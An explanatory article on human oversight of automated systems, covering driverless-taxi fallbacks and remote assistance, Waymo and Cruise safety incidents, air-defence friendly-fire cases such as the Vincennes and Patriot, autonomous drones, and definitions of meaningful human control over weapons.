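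Time is the easiest of these to check in advance. If a person needs five seconds to respond safely and has only two, training won't make up the difference, so the machine needs an automatic response. Crews of Patriot air-defence missiles have had to make decisions under similar time pressure. Authority is also fairly easy to check. The ground staff for NASA's DART spacecraft had none because they had no command link.

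Information and practice are harder to judge from a design document, but an organisation can measure whether its overseers catch errors. It can plant known mistakes in the machine's output, as Skitka's group did, and count how many the overseers find. The test could show that they find only one in ten, which would not be apparent from a job description.

Giving people less to oversee may also help. Suppose a bank's AI system recommends decisions on 200 loan applications a day, and one employee has eight hours to approve them. That allows 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 16 minutes, the employee can either glance at all 200 or properly check 30 chosen at random. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including at least one error. Over a week, the employee would almost certainly find several errors and could start to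 see a pattern.

Most of the individual errors would still get through, so the bank would need an appeals process for the applicants it wrongly refused. Sampling would also be a poor choice for irreversible decisions. But sampling gives the employee a job that a person can do, and the bank can't claim that someone checked all 200.

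## What happens when a driverless vehicle has no driver to fall back on?

A driverless taxi has no safety driver, unlike Uber's test car in Tempe. As a Level 4 vehicle, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, usually by stopping somewhere out of the way. Engineers call the drive to that stop a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

### Pulling over

Software in the car continually checks the sensors, brakes and computers for faults, and compares conditions outside with the operating domain. A taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city in anything but snow or thick fog. The map rules out some roads in advance, but rain can flood a permitted street during a trip.

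The best place to stop depends on which parts still work. If one camera fails, the car may be able to drive another few hundred metres to a parking space. If it can no longer detect the traffic beside it, changing lanes could cause a crash, so it may have to stop where it is with its hazard lights on. Companies fit spare sensors and computers partly so that a single fault doesn't leave the car stopped in traffic.

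Many difficulties don't require the car to stop. A car that meets an unusual road closure may only need someone to work out which route around it is open, so companies employ remote staff to answer such questions.

### Advice and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or suggests a path, and the car's software does the driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over the link.

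Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets remote staff assist a truck but not drive it. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a truck that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described a similar system in its own letter to US Senator Edward Markey. Its remote agents respond to a car's request for help, usually within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for the next one. They don't watch particular cars. The car resolves most requests itself before an agent replies.

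Tesla's staff may drive a car themselves as a last resort, for example to move one that is stuck in a bad position. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

Delay matters much more for remote driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. If someone drove a car remotely at 30 mph with a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, the car would travel 4 metres between filming a pedestrian and receiving the order to brake. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel 1.3 metres.

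*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. A car waiting for advice can stand still or keep driving on its own, so a fraction of a second rarely matters. But the advice may be out of date when it arrives, so the companies have the car check it against what its sensors detect.

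Staffing differs even more. Remote driving would require a driver for every moving car, whereas Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. One agent can serve 43 cars only if few of them need help at the same moment. Outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity the agents have, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in.

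Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the distinction between assisting a vehicle and driving it lets companies avoid accountability. He would ask whether the robotaxi and its remote staff are acceptably safe together. Crash statistics give a partial answer, since they include the effects of what the remote staff did, good or bad.

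### The safety record

The most detailed figures concern Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a driver with those of human drivers in the same areas, across 11 types of crash. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, and a peer-reviewed journal published it. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

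Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The rates below are per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row is based on very few crashes, about 3 where the human rate would have produced about 58. The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169, presumably because a car can do little about someone driving into the back of it.

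Building a fair human benchmark takes some work. Waymo has to report even slight damage to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, while many people never call the police after a minor crash. The headline comparison therefore leaves out minor bumps, and the researchers construct the human rate as follows:

- They take police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways.
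- They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes.
- They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
- They raise the figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of these go unreported.

A crash rate depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Counting only crashes for human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison.

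The correction for unreported injuries matters less. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

The benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would beat it. The results also pool old and new software and don't adjust for the time of day. Analysts caution that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). These are good reasons not to apply the figures to a snowy mountain road, but they seem unlikely to explain an 82% difference on the streets where Waymo operates.

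Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.25, human drivers would cause about 3.4 deaths over Waymo's total mileage. An equally dangerous fleet would cause two or fewer about a third of the time by luck. This is a rough guide, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't report them separately from serious injuries.

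### The Cruise crash

Waymo's safety record doesn't carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, while cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, crashed considerably more often.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Until then, the Cruise car had tracked both her and the other vehicle correctly, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, which summarises an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that it dragged her 20 feet. She was severely injured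 but survived.

Exponent traced this to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car.

Pulling over is sensible after a side impact, because other traffic may hit a car that stays in its lane. But in this crash, the safest thing the car could do was stay where it first stopped, because any further movement was bound to hurt the pedestrian. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its recall notice, as NHTSA quotes it, said the cars might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

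Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account. It played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but a poor connection kept some of them from seeing that part. Its staff didn't mention the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The omission mattered either way, because other Cruise cars had the same fault and regulators needed to know about it to decide whether those cars should stay on the road.

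California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said this was partly because of the failure to disclose. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise eventually ceased operations.

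A Waymo stayed in its lane after hitting a child in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, it had been travelling at 17 mph and stopped almost immediately. The child got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road. Waiting blocked a lane, but it gave a person time to find out what had happened. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its cars are designed to pull over after a collision even without a person's confirmation, so avoiding a repeat of the Cruise crash may still depend on the car detecting what it has hit.

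### A wrong answer about a school bus

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its lights and extends its stop sign. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the sign had folded back, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymos that school year. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, though it had already updated the software on all of them by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it believed the updated cars handled buses better than people do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

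In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. According to the NTSB, six vehicles in all passed the bus, and none crashed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March.

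Markey's office asked whether the agent had lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated information over a slow link. The agent was in Michigan, which makes a foreign licence or a long-distance delay less likely. A simpler explanation is that the agent made a mistake while looking briefly at an unfamiliar scene.

All seven companies had assured the office that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can do this if it detects a cyclist on the path an agent suggested. But the car in Austin had presumably queried an agent about the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little to check the answer against.

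### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Waymo's explanation that a "concentrated spike" in these requests delayed the replies. Cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on, adding to the gridlock, and Waymo halted its service until the next day.

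Suppose 70 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 210 requests a minute, which is plenty if a few dozen cars need help. If 800 cars request help at once, the last ones wait almost four minutes. By then the waiting cars have blocked other streets, and more cars may need help.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. More remote agents would have helped in the power cut, but an earthquake could bring down the mobile network as well. Each car would then have to find a place to stop without help, perhaps on a road that ambulances need.

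Even a car that has stopped safely can't stay where it is indefinitely. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco traffic for so long that some ran out of battery and tow trucks had to remove them, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

### One fault in every car

A more dangerous shutdown happened in Wuhan, China, at the end of March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped on the same evening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger's screen showed a message that help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported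 no injuries.

A driver doing 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs almost 70 metres to stop. A taxi that has stopped just beyond a bend may not be visible from that far away, so it could cause a crash there, whereas on a quiet side street it would only be a nuisance.

Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, but 100 breakdowns in one evening are very unlikely to have been unrelated. Cars that share software or a central server can fail together, as Ariane 5's two identical guidance units did.

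Average failure rates don't reveal the risk of a whole fleet failing at once. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on any evening. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car gets stuck each evening, and a tow truck can deal with it. If they all come from a shared fault, all 1,000 cars stop at once about every three years, but the average failure rate is the same. Crash rates have the same limitation, so even a good record over 271 million miles can't rule out a bad update that makes every car dangerous on the same day.

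Shared software also makes faults much easier to correct. Waymo removed the original school-bus fault from more than 3,000 cars within two weeks of releasing the new version. Nobody could retrain that many human drivers so quickly. A company can also narrow the operating domain of its whole fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* shows that the company changed its operations the same day. Later that year, it paused highway trips nationwide while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones.

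But updates can introduce faults too. The school-bus recall covered software starting with the release of 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update caused the problem. Companies can limit the damage by sending a new version to a few cars first, provided that the fault shows up during the trial. A trial in the summer holidays could miss a fault in how cars respond to school buses, because very few would be on the road.

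## How have automated weapons hit the wrong targets?

A driverless taxi that can't classify what is in front of it can usually slow down or stop, but the crew of an air-defence weapon has no equally safe choice. They may destroy an airliner if they fire, or let a missile through if they wait. Both mistakes have happened, and official investigators have published detailed accounts of several cases.

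### From radar contact to launch

An air-defence system consists of radars, a command computer, launchers, and the missiles or shells they fire. The sequence below follows *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of these systems:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer calculates its speed and path.
2. The computer or the crew classify the object, largely by how it moves. Many systems also send out a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. This is called "identification friend or foe", or IFF. A missing answer doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because the equipment can fail.
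3. The crew judge whether the object is a threat under their rules of engagement.
4. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. The system then launches.

In a manual mode, people authorise each launch and manage the engagement. Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer does more of the work but can't fire until an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator is "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" in automatic mode. When operators have only seconds to decide, there can be almost no difference between the two.

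Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s. Safeguard was built to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a high level of automation made sense. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it may share with airliners and friendly jets.

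### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. It was a scheduled flight to Dubai, running 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and displays, had tracked the airliner correctly. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the flight from the ship's data tapes, which show that the aircraft climbed steadily, stayed inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian code. But key members of the ship's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

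The F-14 label came from a misread IFF signal. An operator selected the airliner on screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the operator's IFF panel accepted replies stayed over the airport until someone moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The panel briefly showed a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis never matched that code to the airliner, but the operator announced an F-14, and others accepted the identification.

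The second error is harder to explain. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the readout on their own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at a similar readout directly in front of them. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The investigators also thought the petty officer might have confused the range and altitude figures. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through only while falling after the missiles hit it.

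The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, while also directing the gunboat battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. The ship broadcast warnings, but it wasn't clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the airliner's pilot probably wasn't monitoring the emergency frequency.

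Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

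The captain of the Sides, a nearby American ship, noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. But he based that judgement partly on how far the aircraft would pass from the Sides, and it was heading towards the Vincennes, so the two ships' situations are only partly comparable.

The crew made mistakes, but the ship's displays also had flaws. The large screens that the captain relied on couldn't show altitude in real time, so checking it meant looking away at a smaller readout. The investigators recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the IFF panel follow the selected aircraft. They recommended no disciplinary action.

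### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery protecting Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its computer's clock was off by about a third of a second.

Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, much as a third has no exact decimal form. The computer stored 0.1 in only 24 bits, which made each tenth about 0.000000095 seconds too short. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error grew to about 0.34 seconds.

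This mattered because of how the radar confirms a target. After it first detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and examines only that region, called the range gate. If the object turns up there, the system treats it as a Scud. If the clock is wrong, the gate is in the wrong place. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional watchdog then called the General Accounting Office, gives these figures:

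| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

A shift of about 137 metres puts the target outside the gate. The last row implies a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 mph, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres, still about four times the 137-metre limit.

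The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the slow drift mattered because programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in some parts of the software but not others. The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings, so the same error in both would have nearly cancelled out. Instead, the computer was subtracting a time with one error from a time with another.

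The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so nobody expected it to run for days. Israeli crews used data recorders on their Patriots and found a 20% shift after eight hours, which they reported on 11 February. American commanders had chosen not to use such recorders because they feared they might shut the system down. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later it warned crews about "very long run times" without specifying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

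Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew could easily have done this every few hours if someone had told them how long the system could run between restarts. A restart might not have saved the 28 soldiers, since Patriots could miss Scuds they had tracked correctly, but the battery would have had a chance to fire.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired on in that campaign, nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were these aircraft.

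In the first case, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, and fired in what they believed was self-defence (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*).

After that, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. When the first launcher became ready, it fired. The interceptor had its own seeker, which found no ballistic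 missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The improvised precaution had turned the order to get ready into an order to fire, and it is dangerous to expect anyone to remember that under attack.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the military's IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters, so a crew with doubts about a track had few ways to check it. The board said that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the campaign involved nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties.

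Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a very accurate classifier would make a substantial share of engagements mistakes. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but two out of 11 engagements is 18%. If errors had been half as common, one in ten engagements would still have hit a friendly aircraft. A crew member deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know the error rate per engagement, because the rate per sortie gives a false sense of security.

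Operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information did not reach operator training. After the system's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, its users learned to react quickly and trust it without question. Training consisted largely of routine drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had faded. Psychologists would expect automation bias in these conditions.

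Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if its manual describes it differently. The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications and added more oversight of firing decisions. But in 2006 tests of new software and a new command arrangement, friendly-fire incidents were still too frequent.

More human control can also weaken a defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives, so this effectively took Patriot out of action. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

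### A gun that nobody aimed

Much simpler weapons can also go wrong. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at a training ground in Lohatlha, South Africa, a computer-assisted Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers. The defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure, though early press reports had speculated about a software fault.

The gun had not selected the soldiers as a target, so this was not a case of misidentification. A twin-barrelled gun of this type fires about 18 rounds per second, so no supervisor could have reacted in time to prevent most of the damage. The relevant protections, like those used around factory robots, are a solid stop that keeps the barrels from turning past a safe angle and a rule against standing anywhere the barrels could point.

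### Machine, data, crew and command

Investigators usually find several faults in an accident, and the table separates them by where they arose.

| | Machine | Data | Crew | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vincennes** | Altitude missing from the main screens | Tracking correct; one IFF reply matched to the wrong aircraft | Reported a climb as a descent | An inexperienced officer in a key air-defence post; poor information on civilian flights |
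| **Dhahran** | Rounding error in the clock | Search region in the wrong place | Ran the system for 100 hours | A vague warning; late software |
| **Patriot, 2003** | Misclassified an aircraft; all-or-nothing automatic mode | Failed IFF, a false track, weak links | Accepted the classification | Training to trust the system; a confusing precaution |
| **Lohatlha** | Mechanical failure | No known fault | No time to act | People within the gun's reach |

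The boundaries between these categories are debatable. The crew at Dhahran left the system on too long only because nobody had told them the time limit, so that entry could just as well go under command.

Still, the distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of fault can worsen another. The Vincennes looks like a case for trusting the machine more, since its tracking data were right and the crew acted on a false story instead, while the Patriot shootdowns look like a case for trusting it less. An officer who had learned only to trust the machine from the 1988 case might have done what the Patriot crews did in 2003.

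The Vincennes and Patriot crews lacked a quick way to test a particular conclusion. An altitude figure on the main screen could have helped the Vincennes crew do this, as could a second radar's track of the same object for the Patriot crews. Hawley similarly argues that crews should learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely. That takes longer training than the Army has been willing to provide, and it helps only if crews have a few seconds to spare.

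### Did a drone choose its own victims in Libya?

The evidence about newer weapons is much more limited. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described fighting there in 2020, when government-aligned forces pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons used. It called such drones lethal autonomous weapons and wrote that their users had programmed them to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

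The report doesn't establish that a drone killed people autonomously, although many news outlets interpreted this passage as describing the first such case. The panel did not identify anyone who died in an autonomous Kargu-2 attack, or show that a particular drone was operating without a person when it struck. The passage also says that forces "remotely engaged" the convoys, which could describe ordinary remote control. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to select the target.

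Wreckage can show a drone's model, but usually not which mode it was in. Investigators would need the drone's internal records or the operator's to find out, and neither is likely to survive or become public. An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible but unproven.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the autonomy is better documented and more limited. Both sides jam the radio links between small attack drones and their pilots, and the picture often breaks up as a drone descends towards its target. Developers have responded with automatic terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful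 attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

The pilot still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack once the link is lost and software is guiding the drone. If that happens 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 30 metres per second takes about 17 seconds to reach it. In that time, the target vehicle might pass a group of civilians, or the software might switch to a similar vehicle beside it. A pilot who still had video and control could swerve away, although a jammed drone without this software may also crash somewhere nobody intended.

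There is little public evidence of how often such drones hit something other than what the pilot selected. The higher success rate measures only how often drones reach their targets, not where the others end up or whether the pilot chose correctly.

### The school in Minab

AI helped people select targets in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

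Nobody has suggested that a weapon picked the school by itself. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

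If the intelligence was out of date, the missile may have gone where its users sent it. The fault would then be in the data, so neither a more accurate weapon nor a stop button would have helped. A person approving the strike could have caught the error only with newer information, such as a recent photograph of the building, and enough time to look at it.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. This doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets long before a war. But the pace makes it important to establish how long each check took. The age of the images, what Maven displayed about the building, and who received the warnings also matter. Even if a human made the final decision, we can't judge without those records whether that person had any real chance of noticing the school.

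## What counts as human control over a weapon?

Knowing whether someone is in, on or out of the loop isn't enough to tell whether people control a weapon. A person may approve every strike and still have little influence on what gets hit, or fire a missile that nobody can recall and know quite well what it will do. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have spent more than a decade looking for a better test.

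### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on UK government policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always operate under human control, and the group wanted to know what that promise ruled out. It asked for meaningful control over individual attacks. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target, would not have meaningful control, nor would a commander who approves a month of attacks in advance.

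In later papers, the group lists the requirements for such control: predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, a chance for people to act in time, and someone who is accountable for the result. Many governments adopted the phrase, probably in part because they didn't have to agree on how much of each was enough.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers, offered a more exact definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They took a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and extended it to machines. It gives two conditions:

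- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a fact changes in a way that should matter to them, the system's behaviour changes too.
- *Tracing*: the system's actions trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the weapon or approve each shot, so a weapon could in principle meet both with nobody watching it.

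### A gun and a drone

Suppose a warship has a gun that shoots down missiles at a range of 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five seconds, so the crew switch the gun to automatic when they expect an attack. The gun then fires at anything that approaches the ship fast enough on a collision course.

The crew want to stop missiles and spare friendly aircraft. The gun responds to speed and course, which at sea distinguish most missiles from most other objects. It can't distinguish a missile from a friendly jet that flies straight at the ship, but the crew can make up for this by keeping jets away while the gun is on automatic. Tracking is therefore fairly good if we count the crew's procedures as well as the gun. Tracing depends on the officer who switches the mode. The condition isn't met if an officer doesn't know or forgets that a weapon is on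 automatic, as happened with a Patriot battery in 2003.

The second weapon is a loitering drone. It circles over an area 20 kilometres square for up to two hours, scans for the signals of air-defence radars, and dives on the first radar it detects. Its commander wants to destroy the radar, but not if it stands beside a crowded hospital. The drone cannot detect hospitals, so if the enemy parks the radar next to one, the drone still attacks. It fails the tracking condition on this point even if it never mistakes anything else for a radar.

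The commander may know all this and launch anyway. Tracing would then hold, and there would be someone to blame, but the drone still wouldn't respond to a fact that matters. A person can be accountable for a weapon that isn't under human control, which is a good reason for having two conditions.

The theory doesn't specify how many reasons a weapon has to track. A human pilot might also miss the hospital. And a weapon could perfectly follow its users' criminal intentions, so even full control wouldn't make an attack lawful.

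### The Pentagon's directive

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari 2026), a legal working paper, still uses the 2023 version. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that no single level suits every weapon, and that exercising judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon rather than controlling it manually.

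The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) includes certain "fire and forget" missiles here.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further input.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can do the same, but a person can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

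The same missile can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, describes a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the missile to loiter over an area and find a tank for itself, it is autonomous. This classification is sensible because control is a relationship between people and a machine. It also means an inspector couldn't tell from the missile alone which rules apply to it.

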